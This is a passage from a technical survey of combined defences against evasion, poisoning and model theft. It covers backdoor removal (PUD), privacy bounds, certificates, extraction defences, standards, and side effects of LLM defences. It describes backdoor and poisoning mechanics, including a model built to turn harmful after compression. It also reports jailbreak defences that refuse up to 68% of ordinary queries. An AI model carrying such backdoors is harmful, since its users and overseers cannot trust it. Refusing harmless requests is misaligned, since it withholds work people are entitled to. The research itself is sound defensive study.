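Niu and colleagues also prove a result for a linear classifier. Let $r$ be the adversarial change, $P$ the trigger pattern and $r_P$ the part of $r$ that lies along $P$. With $\ell$ poisoned images, $K$ classes and a margin $\tau$ between classes, write $a=\ell|P|^2$ and $c=\sqrt2K/(e^\tau+K)$. Then, under some assumptions about the margin and the attack budget,

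$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|}\ \ge\ \frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,a}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2a^2+(a+c)^2}}.$$

The right side grows with the number of poisoned images and the strength of the trigger, but never exceeds 0.38. Niu and colleagues conclude that the change is "very similar" to the trigger, which overstates the theorem, since 0.38 allows an angle of 67 degrees between them. Still, 0.38 is far more than the share of about 0.02 that a random change to the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have.

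If an infected network's adversarial examples resemble triggered images, a defender can use them to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. The method, Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), starts from an infected network and a small set of images, some of which may be poisoned. It first removes suspect images with SPECTRE, a filter that looks for statistical outliers, and then repeats five steps:

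1. Make adversarial examples from the images and fine-tune the network on them, keeping each image's original label.
2. Fine-tune on the unaltered images to recover accuracy lost in step 1.
3. Average the network's weights with those from earlier rounds, which improves its resistance to both attacks.
4. Compare the averaged network's answers with those of the original infected network. Where they disagree, the image is probably poisoned, because only the infected network still responds to the trigger. Remove these images and run SPECTRE again.
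5. Train in reverse on the removed images, raising the loss instead of lowering it, with a penalty that keeps the weights from moving too far.

As the backdoor fades, step 1 turns into ordinary adversarial training. The repeated cleaning matters because a poisoned image with a false label would teach the network the backdoor again.

The table compares attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with those under two defences built only for backdoors. Adversarial neuron pruning removes neurons that malfunction when the defender perturbs the weights.

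| Backdoor trigger | No defence | Neural Cleanse | Adversarial neuron pruning | PUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Blended image | 100% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Wave pattern | 99% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 99% | Fails | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Slight warping of the image | 99.5% | Fails | 0.6% | 0.8% |

PUD beat neuron pruning by about one percentage point at most, and pruning did slightly better on the warped images. PUD's main advantage here is that it didn't need clean data. The other two methods had a clean sample of 5% of the training data, while PUD had a 10% sample that included poison. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94–95% to 92–94%.

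Against evasion, PUD had 76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 77% for adversarial training, and higher ordinary accuracy (92% vs. 89%). On German traffic signs, it was less robust than adversarial training (68% vs. 71%) but had higher ordinary accuracy (98% vs. 92%).

These figures may overstate robustness, because robust accuracy this high on CIFAR-10 suggests a weak attack, as in Szyller and Asokan's study. Niu and colleagues used only projected gradient descent. In another of their experiments, PUD's robust accuracy was 59% on a network repaired after the blended attack. PUD also took 1.9 times as much computation as the team's earlier method, which was designed only to erase backdoors.

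They did not test PUD against an attacker who knew about the defence, but they did test it against AdvDoor, a backdoor designed to escape detection by using an adversarial change as its trigger. SPECTRE alone found 2,740 of 5,000 poisoned images, while PUD found 4,988. AdvTrojan would be a harder test because its network resists ordinary adversarial examples until the trigger appears, so step 1 might produce few images that resemble the trigger.

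Nor did the experiments cover theft. PUD would probably erase an owner's backdoor watermark along with an attacker's backdoor.

### What differential privacy guarantees against poisoning

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extended the one-record guarantee of differential privacy to an attacker who changes $k$ records. Let $J(D)$ be the average harm that a model trained on $D$ causes, such as its loss on a set of road signs, where the average is over the random noise in training. If $\tilde D$ is the poisoned data and $\delta_{dp}=0$, then

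$$J(\tilde D)\ \le\ e^{k\epsilon_{dp}}\,J(D).$$

The proof works by changing one record at a time. Each change can multiply the average harm by at most $e^{\epsilon_{dp}}$, so $k$ changes can multiply it by at most $e^{k\epsilon_{dp}}$. By a matching result, an attacker who wants to shrink some quantity, such as the distance between the trained model and a model the attacker chose, can't reduce it below $e^{-k\epsilon_{dp}}$ times its original value.

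Suppose that, without poison, there is a 1% chance that training produces a network that misreads a particular stop sign:

| Privacy budget $\epsilon_{dp}$ | Poisoned records | Largest possible increase | Guaranteed limit on the 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 22,000 times | None |
| 3 | 1 | 20 times | 20% |
| 3 | 10 | More than 10 trillion times | None |

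A probability can't exceed 100%, so the bound gives no guarantee once the factor passes 100. It is useful only while $k\epsilon_{dp}$ stays small. Carlini and colleagues' buyer of expired domains could control 40,000 images. To limit the factor to 2.7 against that buyer, the road-sign company would need a privacy budget of 0.000025, which would require so much noise that the network could hardly learn anything.

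The standard private training algorithm has a small positive $\delta_{dp}$, which weakens the guarantee. Ma and colleagues need $\delta_{dp}=0$ to prove that no number of poisoned records can bring the attacker's distance from the chosen model to exactly zero.

They also built attacks that assume the attacker knows the whole training set, the learning algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the random values drawn from it. This is a demanding test, though they ran it only on small regression models. On a data set of 317 artificial points with a budget of 0.1, changing 10 points had little effect, but the damage grew as the number of changed points rose from 20 to 100. On records of 310 orthopaedic patients, they pushed the model towards classifying a group of ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. With a budget of 1, changing 100 of 1,598 wine records raised the model's quality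 rating for one of the worst wines.

All the attacks did less harm than the bound allows. Ma and colleagues give two possible reasons: the bound ignores how a particular model learns, and better attacks may exist. Waheed and colleagues' language-model experiment supports the first, since private training stopped their smaller backdoor attack even though the bound was already meaningless at that size. Private training failed against the larger attack, so a company can't count on protection where the proof doesn't apply.

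A single training method can therefore give a formal guarantee against both membership inference and very small amounts of poison, but it leaves the trained network open to evasion and extraction. Ma and colleagues note that earlier researchers had also used differential privacy against evasion. Those defences randomised the classifier's predictions, while Ma and colleagues randomise only the training.

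Other researchers have combined private and adversarial training. In one study that Duddu, Zhang and Asokan describe, the combined method did worse on new data. In another, the developers averaged the gradients from several altered copies of each record before clipping. The extra copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee, because clipping still limits the record's total influence. These methods are designed to counter evasion and protect privacy, and any protection against poisoning still depends on the bound above.

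### Certificates for training and use

A certificate covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks by someone who knows the defence. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, produced the first deterministic certificate that covers poisoning and evasion together. Suppose a poisoner can change every pixel in the training data by up to $\epsilon$. Let $\Theta$ be the set of all weights that training could then produce, and $S$ the set of all versions of a test image that an evasion attacker could make. The prediction is certified if

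$$f_\theta(x')=y\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta\text{ and every }x'\in S.$$

Nobody can train on every possible poisoned data set, so FullCert calculates with ranges. Each pixel starts as a range of values, and each training step produces ranges that contain every possible result, so the final weights are ranges too. FullCert then runs the test image through the network, also as ranges, and issues a certificate if the correct class scores highest in every case. It may fail to certify a safe prediction, but barring rounding errors, it never issues a false certificate.

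The ranges widen at every training step. Suppose a weight lies between 0.50 and 0.52, and the next update will subtract something between 0.01 and 0.03. The new weight lies between 0.47 and 0.51, so the range has widened from 0.02 to 0.04. Because subtraction always adds the two widths, long training makes the ranges too wide to certify anything.

Lorenz and colleagues therefore used very small limits. On a toy data set of two-dimensional points, they certified 75% of predictions against changes of up to 0.001. On handwritten 1s and 7s, they certified 60% against changes of up to 0.0001, where guessing would be right half the time. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file records them in steps of about 0.004, so the certificate for digits covers only changes of up to about a fortieth of one step. Training the network first on 100 samples that the attacker couldn't touch raised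 the certified accuracy.

Lorenz and colleagues compared FullCert with BagFlip, which trains 1,000 models and combines them. BagFlip's guarantees hold with high probability rather than certainty, and they cover an attacker who changes a few pixels or labels by any amount. Each method worked only for the kind of change it was designed for. A sticker on a sign is closer to the changes BagFlip handles, but few companies could afford to train a large network 1,000 times.

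Later certification work has concentrated on the training data. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) use bounds on the weights to work out how much a poisoner could change the model, what would happen if the owner deleted a record, and how much an answer reveals about one person's data. Their poisoner can alter many records slightly or replace a few completely. For privacy, the service adds noise to its answers after training, and an answer needs less noise if the bounds prove that swapping a record can't change it. The framework deals only with changes to training data, so it doesn't cover evasion.

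*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) replaces the overly conservative guarantees of methods like FullCert with exact ones. It writes the training steps and the attacker's choices as one optimisation problem, whose solution gives both the worst possible poisoning attack and the guarantee. The result holds for one set of starting weights and one order of the data, and it covers only poisoning.

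### Combined defences against extraction

*A Comprehensive Defense Framework Against Model Extraction Attacks* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes AMAO, a system that links defences against model extraction at several stages. The service hinders extraction through how it trains the model and how it answers queries, and afterwards it looks for evidence of theft.

One defence against model theft begins with adversarial training. A thief learns the most about a model from images near the boundary between two classes, and many thieves find these images by making adversarial examples. After adversarial training, the same small change to an image often fails to move it across the boundary, so the thief learns less from each answer and has to send more queries, which makes the thief easier to catch. This reasoning does not apply to a thief who sends unrelated photographs. Khaled and colleagues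 tested that kind of theft and found robust models easier to steal.

AMAO then flags queries on which the model has low confidence, and treats customers who send many of them as suspects. In each group of $M$ queries from a suspect, it falsifies one answer by giving the least likely class. The best answer to falsify is the one with the widest gap between the most and least likely classes, but the service has to answer each query before it sees the next. AMAO therefore leaves the answers to the first 37% of the group unchanged, then falsifies the answer to the first query whose gap is wider than all the earlier ones. For large groups, this rule picks the best query 37% of the time.

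A thief might notice if two nearly identical pictures got different answers, so AMAO stores a 64-bit summary of each image it gave a falsified answer for and repeats that answer when the suspect sends a similar image. The falsified answers make the copy less accurate and also serve as a watermark, because the owner can later check whether a suspected copy gives the same wrong answers. The victim network never trains on the falsified answers, so they shouldn't conflict with adversarial training as a backdoor watermark can.

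Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues (2025) follow a similar plan in *RADEP*. Their detector also measures how often and how regularly a customer sends queries, and the more suspicious a query is, the more the service distorts its answer. They tested three extraction attacks on four image data sets. The table gives the stolen copy's accuracy in four of the 24 settings. The single defences are earlier methods that alter the service's answers.

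| Data set and what the thief sees | No defence | Single defence | RADEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, labels only | 91% | 87% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 69% | 63% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, all probabilities | 73% | 71% | 69% |
| Imagenette, all probabilities | 88% | 78% | 70% |

Across all 24 settings, RADEP cut the copy's accuracy by 4 to 26 percentage points. Adversarial training contributed little to this. When Chakraborty and colleagues tested it alone against one attack in eight settings, it lowered the copy's accuracy by at most four points and once raised it by one. A drop that small could result from lower accuracy in the victim itself. Most of RADEP's benefit must therefore come from the distorted answers.

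Honest customers may receive altered answers because the detector makes mistakes. It classified 96% of queries correctly in the best case and 73% in the worst, which was on pictures of clothing. Chakraborty and colleagues call the effect on legitimate queries minimal, but give no accuracy figures for the answers honest customers receive. The computing time is modest at this scale. Adversarial training took between 8.5 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes, and altering an answer took 15 to 60 milliseconds.

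Jiang and colleagues tested AMAO against several attackers who know the defence, including thieves who spread their queries over many accounts, and report that it remained effective. Chakraborty and colleagues also claim that RADEP resists attackers who adapt, but they report results only for the three standard attacks.

Both systems include adversarial training, but neither team tested its models against evasion or poisoned training data. RADEP also plants a backdoor watermark in an adversarially trained network, a combination that lowered robust accuracy in Szyller and Asokan's experiments. Without robust accuracy figures, it is unclear whether the same happened in RADEP. A less accurate copy may still help an attacker evade the original model, as Papernot and colleagues' surrogates did.

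Some newer watermarks are designed to survive both extraction and later attempts to remove them. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) presents a removal attack that cuts the success rates of existing watermarks by at least 89%. The attack exploits the boundaries these watermarks create between ordinary images and their marked versions. The paper's proposed replacement avoids such boundaries by putting unrelated images into a new class. With this design, at least 70% of the mark survives extraction and removal together. Szyller and Asokan attributed the loss of robustness in watermarked networks to similar pockets near ordinary images, so the new design might also help against evasion, but that needs a separate test.

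Like HoneypotNet, *T2S* (2026) simulates the theft in advance. It trains a mock stolen copy and adjusts the original model until the copy reliably inherits the watermark. Both watermarks cover two stages of one threat, theft. Zhu and colleagues come closer to covering two threats, because they designed their watermark to avoid making evasion easier. In their tests, adversarial fine-tuning made the watermark harder to detect, but it still did better than two older ones.

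The road-sign company could try to cover all three threats by repairing its network with PUD and then using AMAO's query detection and falsified answers. The repair would not erase a watermark, because AMAO puts its marks in the answers. But AMAO uses the network's confidence to judge customers, and adversarial training tends to make a network less confident about ordinary images. The company would have to reset the detection threshold after the repair, or it might give wrong answers to honest customers.

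## Shared taxonomies, risk assessments and standards

A company that wants protection from all three threats has to combine several defences, often from different suppliers and teams. A shared framework could help by giving specialists in evasion and in theft the same terms for describing attackers, by ranking the risks, or by listing required controls that a customer or auditor can check. It could also provide test evidence that the defences still work when all of them are in place. Only such testing would reveal a conflict between defences, and it is the most expensive of the four kinds of help to provide.

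### Four directions of attack

Wang and Luan offer a vocabulary based on two assets, data and models. They classify each attack by which asset the attacker works from and which asset the attacker changes or obtains.

| Direction | What the attacker does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data to data | Transforms protected data to defeat the protection | Decrypting data without the key, removing a watermark from images |
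| Data to model | Uses data to make a model misbehave | Poisoning, harmful fine-tuning, jailbreaks |
| Model to data | Uses a model to learn about its training data | Membership inference, reconstructing training images |
| Model to model | Uses a model's answers to build another model | Extraction |

The scheme makes it easy to describe a chain of attacks, because the end point of one attack can be the starting point of another. For example, an attacker could reconstruct images from a model, train a new model on them, and claim to have collected the data independently.

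Wang and Luan say that earlier surveys lacked this wider view, but they compare their work with six surveys that each cover one kind of attack. They leave out broader surveys, such as those by Papernot and colleagues and by Duddu and colleagues.

Their vocabulary is also weak on evasion. They set classical adversarial examples aside because other surveys cover them thoroughly, so one of the three main threats has no fixed class. They class a thief's use of a stolen copy to make adversarial examples as data to data. But an adversarial example makes a model misbehave, much as a jailbreak does, and they discuss jailbreaks under data to model. Yet in their summary table they count jailbreak success as a measure of data-to-data attacks. If two teams divided their testing by these classes, each might assume the other was testing jailbreaks.

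Wang and Luan also list the attacks that each type of defence addresses. They say defensive training partly works against adversarial examples, poisoning, extraction and membership inference, but is costly, scales poorly and lowers accuracy. Yet adversarial training, the best-known method of this type, can make membership inference more successful and some backdoors easier to plant. A table that records only the attacks a defence helps against does not show these effects. Elsewhere, Wang and Luan warn that defences can interfere with one another, citing Khaled and colleagues' finding that robust models are easier to steal, though that finding has only partial support.

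Their most useful contribution is a proposal for testing. Evaluators would launch several attacks at once or in sequence. They would report the worst-case success rate, how much one attack amplifies another, and how much ordinary performance suffers. At least one simulated attacker would know about the defences and adapt to them. A simple measure of amplification would be

$$\text{success of } B \text{ after } A \;-\; \text{success of } B \text{ alone}.$$

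By this measure, poisoning amplified membership inference by 52 percentage points in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment.

Wang and Luan's own experiments don't follow this proposal. Most of their results are separate tables for each class of attack. They also present a case study in which they carry out four attacks in sequence on a classifier of medical images:

1. They removed watermarks from the images. Detection rates fell from between 67% and 100% to at most 25%.
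2. They added 50 poisoned images to the training data, which cut the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 86%. The method they used is supposed to leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so a drop of this size might give the attacker away.
3. They extracted copies of the poisoned classifier, which were 35% to 36% accurate.
4. They reconstructed training images, apparently from one of the copies, and trained another model on them. It was 20% accurate.

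They didn't steal an unpoisoned classifier for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether poisoning helped or hindered the theft. They also didn't test a defence across the four stages. The case study shows that someone can carry out these attacks one after another, but not that the attacks affect each other. The survey therefore provides a vocabulary with some gaps and a good design for joint tests, but no tested defence.

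### Putting different attacks on one scale

A company with a limited budget needs to know which attack to worry about first. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a largely automated way to rank attacks. The system's owner picks one type of attacker, such as a customer, and fills in a questionnaire about what that attacker can do and how much harm different failures would cause. FRAME then gives every attack on its list a score from 0 to 10.

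The score combines three things. Feasibility depends on the conditions an attack needs, such as being able to alter the training data. FRAME multiplies the owner's ratings of these conditions, takes a logarithm and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The success rate comes from published experiments on similar systems. Impact rises with the number and severity of the harms. With feasibility $F$, success rate $R$ and impact $I$, the score is

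$$S=\min(10\,L\,I,\ 10), \qquad L = 1-(1-F_dR_d)(1-F_pR_p),$$

where $d$ stands for a digital attack, such as an altered upload, and $p$ for a physical one, such as a sticker.

Suppose evading the road-sign network has a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.9 for digital attacks, and 0.5 and 0.6 for physical ones. Then $L = 1-(1-0.72)(1-0.30) = 0.804$. With an impact of 0.9, the score is 7.2.

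These scores can rank the attacks on one system, but they are a poor guide to how safe it is. FRAME rescales feasibility relative to the other attacks on the list, so the most feasible attack always scores 1, however difficult it is.

Shapira and colleagues applied FRAME to a model that ranks product reviews for an online shop. The highest risk was evasion by someone who submits many versions of a review and watches where each one appears, which scored 5.984. Extraction scored 2.682. They then estimated the effect of adversarial training, which they took to reduce the success rate of evasion to 30%:

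$$5.984 \times 0.3 = 1.795.$$

This calculation counts the success rate twice, because the original score already includes one. For a purely digital attack, the new rate should replace the old one. For example, if an attack scored 6.0 with an 80% success rate, cutting that rate to 30% should give $6.0\times 0.3/0.8 = 2.25$, but FRAME's method gives 1.8. The method therefore understates the remaining risk unless the original attack always succeeded.

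Shapira and colleagues left every other score unchanged, reasoning that adversarial training doesn't directly reduce those risks. This is a bigger problem for integrated defence, because the training might increase them. In Khaled and colleagues' experiment on house numbers, copies of a robust model were up to 14% more accurate than copies of an ordinary one. If the review model's extraction score rose by 14%, it would go from 2.682 to 3.06 and become the system's highest risk. Results on house numbers can't predict results on product reviews, but they show how one side effect could change the ranking.

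FRAME also scores attacks one at a time. Shapira and colleagues note that a thief could use a copy of the review model to develop further attacks, but they list extraction only as a threat to privacy.

FRAME's evaluation covered six real systems, including an email malware filter and a satellite communication system. The people who worked on each system agreed with FRAME's choice of the most serious risks. Three experts in adversarial machine learning gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. But the experts had already seen FRAME's results, and they discussed them as a group before filling in a joint questionnaire. The test would have been stronger if they had first ranked the attacks independently. The evaluation also included no attempt to carry out the attacks.

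The success rates have weaknesses too. A language model extracted them from research papers, and Shapira and colleagues found an average accuracy of 0.8 when they checked 50 records by hand. Published success rates may also be higher than real attackers achieve, since researchers have little reason to publish attacks that fail. A non-specialist can use FRAME's risk ranking, but the company would still have to measure how its defences affect one another.

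### What the main standards cover

Four documents show how standards bodies, lawmakers and security organisations treat the three threats. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), known as AI 100-2, is the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks and defences, not the 2026 survey with the same title. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), or EN 304 223, is a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI.

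| Document | Evasion | Poisoning | Theft | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Listed for predictive AI | Listed for predictive and generative AI | Extraction listed for predictive AI | Voluntary |
| MITRE ATLAS | Listed | Listed | Extraction through queries listed | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Named | Named | Not named, but "confidentiality attacks" may include it | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
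| ETSI EN 304 223 | Systems must withstand adversarial attacks | Threat models should include it | Developers must protect confidential weights and limit attacks through the query service | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

#### NIST and MITRE

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, published in March 2025, separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI, such as chatbots, and groups attacks on each by the attacker's aim. For predictive AI, it classes evasion as a violation of integrity and model extraction as a breach of privacy. The index for generative AI lists neither attack. It places jailbreaks under prompt injection and has no separate entry for unauthorised distillation of a language model. In June 2025, NIST reported an error on the page containing the index for predictive AI.

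The taxonomy is meant to give other standards a common language. NIST deliberately leaves out how an organisation should act on the evidence about attacks and defences, and it does not recommend how much risk to accept. The document therefore provides vocabulary and advice on defences, but no ranking or required controls.

MITRE organises ATLAS by the steps of an attack, such as gaining access, preparing the attack and taking information out. This structure is useful for describing attackers with more than one goal. ATLAS lists extracting a model as a way of taking information out, and building a substitute model as a way of preparing another attack. A security team could use these entries to describe someone who copies the road-sign network and then uses the copy for evasion. ATLAS also lists defences and the attacks they counter but, like Wang and Luan's table, it doesn't show what a defence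 might make worse.

#### The EU's AI Act

The 2024 text of Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. Model extraction doesn't fit this requirement well, as it didn't fit DARPA's GARD programme, because copying a model doesn't change its outputs.

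These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the AI Act, partly because the technical standards providers needed were late. The National Law Review reports that it took effect on 27 July and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm VdA, the rules for high-risk systems built into products will apply from 2 August 2028.

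Under the 2024 text, the road-sign service could count as a stand-alone high-risk system if a city used it as a safety component in managing road traffic. If a carmaker built the network into its vehicles, vehicle-approval law would apply, and Article 15 wouldn't apply directly.

#### ETSI's baseline

ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. A companion document covers how to assess whether a system complies. The standard divides the life of a system, from design to disposal, into phases that ETSI maps to the stages in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology. For evaluating threats, ETSI refers readers to ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, as well as to ATLAS and an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy.

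Many of ETSI's requirements concern ordinary security practice, such as keeping an inventory of models and data, controlling access to them, and separating development systems from the rest. These can help against several threats at once without changing the model. For example, ETSI suggests that a developer limit how fast customers can send queries, to make reverse engineering harder and to stop an attacker from rapidly poisoning a model. In the road-sign example, this would help against poisoning only if the company trained on its customers' uploads. A query limit can't alter the network's decision boundaries or erase a watermark, so it is less likely to cause the conflicts found among training methods.

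### How close they come to requiring joint tests

NIST comes closest to asking for joint tests. It recommends that researchers evaluate a new defence on several qualities of trustworthy AI, such as accuracy, robustness and fairness, "instead of evaluating each attribute in isolation". It doesn't specifically call for tests against evasion, poisoning and theft together, but the same method would work for them.

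The method is to plot each option by its scores and discard any option that another one beats on at least one score and matches on the rest. The remaining options form the Pareto front, where improving one score means giving up some of another. For example, Thakkar and colleagues' new watermark for clothing images preserved more robust accuracy than an ordinary one, but the ordinary one was harder for a thief to remove. Neither is better on both scores, so the owner has to decide whether to worry more about evasion or about a thief who alters the stolen weights. NIST acknowledges that evaluating several qualities at once takes more resources and can make it hard to tell whether a new defence is an improvement.

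Article 9 of the AI Act, in its 2024 text, contains a duty related to Article 15. It requires a provider's risk management to take account of how the Act's requirements for high-risk systems interact. This could cover a security measure that makes a system less accurate, since the Act requires both security and accuracy. It less clearly covers two security measures that weaken each other, and Article 9 doesn't prescribe a test for such conflicts.

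ETSI requires developers and operators to address the security risks that arise whenever they introduce or update a setting, at any stage of a system's life. This rule concerns risk management in general and doesn't mention conflicts between defences, but a new defence usually involves a new setting, so a careful company could use the rule to check for side effects. For example, developers often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision. According to NIST, an attacker can prepare a language model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after compression, so a company that tested only the original would miss the problem.

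### Whether a list of threats encourages separate defences

A complete list of threats could make the problem worse if companies choose one defence for each item. Suppose the road-sign company works through Article 15 this way. It chooses adversarial training for adversarial examples, pruning for poisoned data, and a backdoor watermark in case someone steals the model. It can show an auditor evidence that each defence works alone. But pruning can ruin the other two, as it did in Duddu, Zhang and Asokan's experiments on images of faces. The company's network would then have little resistance to evasion and no usable watermark, even though the company had chosen a defence for every item on the list.

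The objection has some merit because several of these frameworks, including Wang and Luan's table and ATLAS, already pair attacks with defences. FRAME lowers only the score of the attack that a defence targets. A busy compliance team could easily treat the defences on such a list as separate purchases.

Shortening the list of threats would not help, because the company needs it to decide which attacks to run in a joint test, and the list makes it easier to see which combinations nobody has tested. If the company has one defence for each of three threats, evaluating them separately means running three attacks, each on a model with a single defence. It could instead run the same three attacks on the finished model, with all its defences in place. That would take about the same effort and would show whether the combination works. The company would need more tests to find out which defence caused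 a failure, or to check for attacks that make one another more effective.

A standard could therefore require providers to report every relevant score for the finished model, along with its ordinary accuracy. This would be difficult for a supplier that sells only one part of a system, such as a marked data set, and never sees the finished model. ETSI already requires developers to tell system operators about security threats that the developers can't resolve. Under a similar duty to disclose known conflicts, the data supplier would have to warn the road-sign company that adversarial training may erase the mark.

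## Side effects among defences for language models

A supplier can only warn customers about conflicts that somebody has measured, and most measurements so far come from small image classifiers. Large language models differ in ways that could change the results. Attackers write prompts instead of altering pixels, and developers rarely train a large model from scratch for each defence. They usually adjust the weights of a finished model or add a filter that checks its prompts or answers.

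Defences for language models often change risks they don't target, so the general finding carries over. It is still unclear whether the particular conflicts between defences against evasion, poisoning and theft do too.

### What one defence does to other risks

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, compared 32 defended language models with their undefended versions. They made 18 themselves by applying six defences to three open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The other 14 had 7 to 13 billion parameters and were released by the developers of various defences. Safety defences trained a model to refuse harmful requests or forget dangerous knowledge. Fairness defences reduced stereotyped answers. Privacy defences made a model forget sensitive data or, in one case, used differentially private training.

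The team scored nine risks, three each for safety, fairness and privacy. The safety scores covered toxic replies, obeying harmful instructions and refusing harmless questions. The fairness scores covered failing to recognise stereotypes, agreeing with them and answering loaded questions about social groups. The privacy scores covered whether a model agreed with people's judgements about privacy, answered direct requests for private information, and revealed real email addresses from its training data.

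None of these scores measures poisoning or model theft. "Privacy leakage" in this study means leaking training data, not the model itself. The study barely covers evasion either, because jailbreak-style prompts appear only in the test for toxic replies. It is therefore evidence that defences for language models interact, but it provides almost no evidence about the three main threats.

For a risk score $p$, the team calculated

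$$\text{relative change}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\times 100\%.$$

A privacy defence called NPO raised the share of harmful instructions that the smallest model failed to refuse from 37% to 50%, a relative increase of 35%. The team left out 26 comparisons in which the initial risk was close to zero, because tiny changes there produce huge percentage changes.

| Models | Comparisons | Other risk rose | Other risk fell | No clear change |
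|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 made for the study | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| 14 released by developers | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| All 32 | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

Meng and colleagues conclude that most side effects make another risk worse. That conclusion depends heavily on the released models, whose training they didn't control. In their own models, side effects raised and lowered other risks almost equally often.

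The counts also don't reflect the size of an effect. A statistically significant relative increase counts as a conflict whether it is 2% or over 100%. Szyller and Asokan, by contrast, ignored small losses. The significance test compares five runs that differ in the random choice of words in the answers, so it can't show whether retraining the defence would produce the same side effect.

Whether a defence tended to raise or lower other risks depended on its purpose. In the 18 models made for the study, fairness defences raised other risks 22 times and lowered them 8 times, while safety defences raised them 9 times and lowered them 17 times. The scoring may explain part of this difference. Several scores count refusals, so a model that learns to refuse more will also seem safer on private or loaded questions.

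Testing a language model only with direct requests for private information can miss an increase in leakage. One safety defence made the smallest model 31% less likely to answer such requests, but 13% more likely to reveal email addresses in response to prompts designed to extract them. A released Mistral model with the same type of defence showed no change on direct requests, but its leakage rose by 60%.

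The side effects also depended on the underlying model, as they had in *Defenses at Odds*. One safety method worsened the smallest model's judgements about privacy by 28% but improved the other two models' judgements by 9% and 3%.

### Neurons that two risks share

To find out why a defence against one risk might raise another, Meng and colleagues examined individual neurons in seven cases. For each risk, they chose a word that signals it, such as "Sure" in reply to a harmful instruction, and ranked neurons by their contribution to the probability of that word. They then raised and lowered the activity of each neuron that ranked highly for both the risk the defence targets and the other risk it affects.

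Raising the activity of some neurons reduced one of the two risks and increased the other. Each case had between 30 and 185 such neurons. In the five cases where a defence had raised another risk, returning these neurons to their original activity undid 22% to 95% of the rise in the signal word's probability. Doing the same to random neurons from the same layers had less effect.

This suggested fixing the problem by freezing the weights attached to these neurons while training the defence. In the NPO example, the share of harmful instructions the model failed to refuse had risen from 37% to 50%. With 83 neurons frozen, it rose only to 42%, and the privacy defence still met its target. Freezing removed at least 35% of the increase in all five cases, and scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

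Unlike the memorisation account, this explanation concerns behaviours that share parts of a network and does not depend on what the model remembers about particular records. It also gives some support to the idea that joint work can fix conflicts with acceptable trade-offs. But the neurons explain only part of the effect, and a developer has to know which two risks to examine before looking for those neurons. In one case, freezing them reduced the affected risk below its level before the defence, so freezing must do more than block the side effect.

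### What jailbreak defences cost in usefulness

A defence can also make a model less useful without changing any other security risk. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of usefulness for 11 jailbreak defences on six open models. The table gives results for one of these models, Mistral-7B. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Defence | Unsafe questions not refused | Ordinary queries fully refused | Maths problems solved | Tokens generated per query |
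|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 2% | 55% | 436 |
| Self-Defend: checks the request before answering | 1% | 68% | 1% | 468 |
| Perplexity filter: blocks improbable text | 27.5% | 43% | 55% | 480 |
| SmoothLLM: processes several altered prompts | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% | 2,627 |
| PriorityGoal: tells the model to put safety first | 11% | 0% | 48% | 340 |

Self-Defend blocked almost every unsafe question but made Mistral nearly useless. It did much better on Llama-3.1-8B, where it cut the share of unsafe questions not refused from 7.5% to 1.5%. Maths accuracy stayed at 81% and full refusals of ordinary queries rose only from 1.6% to 4.4%, but accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 14%.

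PriorityGoal looks like the best compromise for Mistral, but with it Llama failed to refuse 26% of unsafe questions, up from 7.5%, and its maths accuracy fell from 81% to 8%. A company therefore can't choose a jailbreak defence based on results from someone else's model.

SmoothLLM mainly costs computation. On Mistral it took about six times as long per query and used six times as much energy.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the perplexity filter fully refused 43% to 45% of ordinary queries on every model, perhaps because real users' messages are less tidy than the exam questions used in benchmarks. They recommend the filter as often the safest default for general assistants because it takes little compute and preserves benchmark accuracy, but these refusal rates are a reason to doubt that recommendation.

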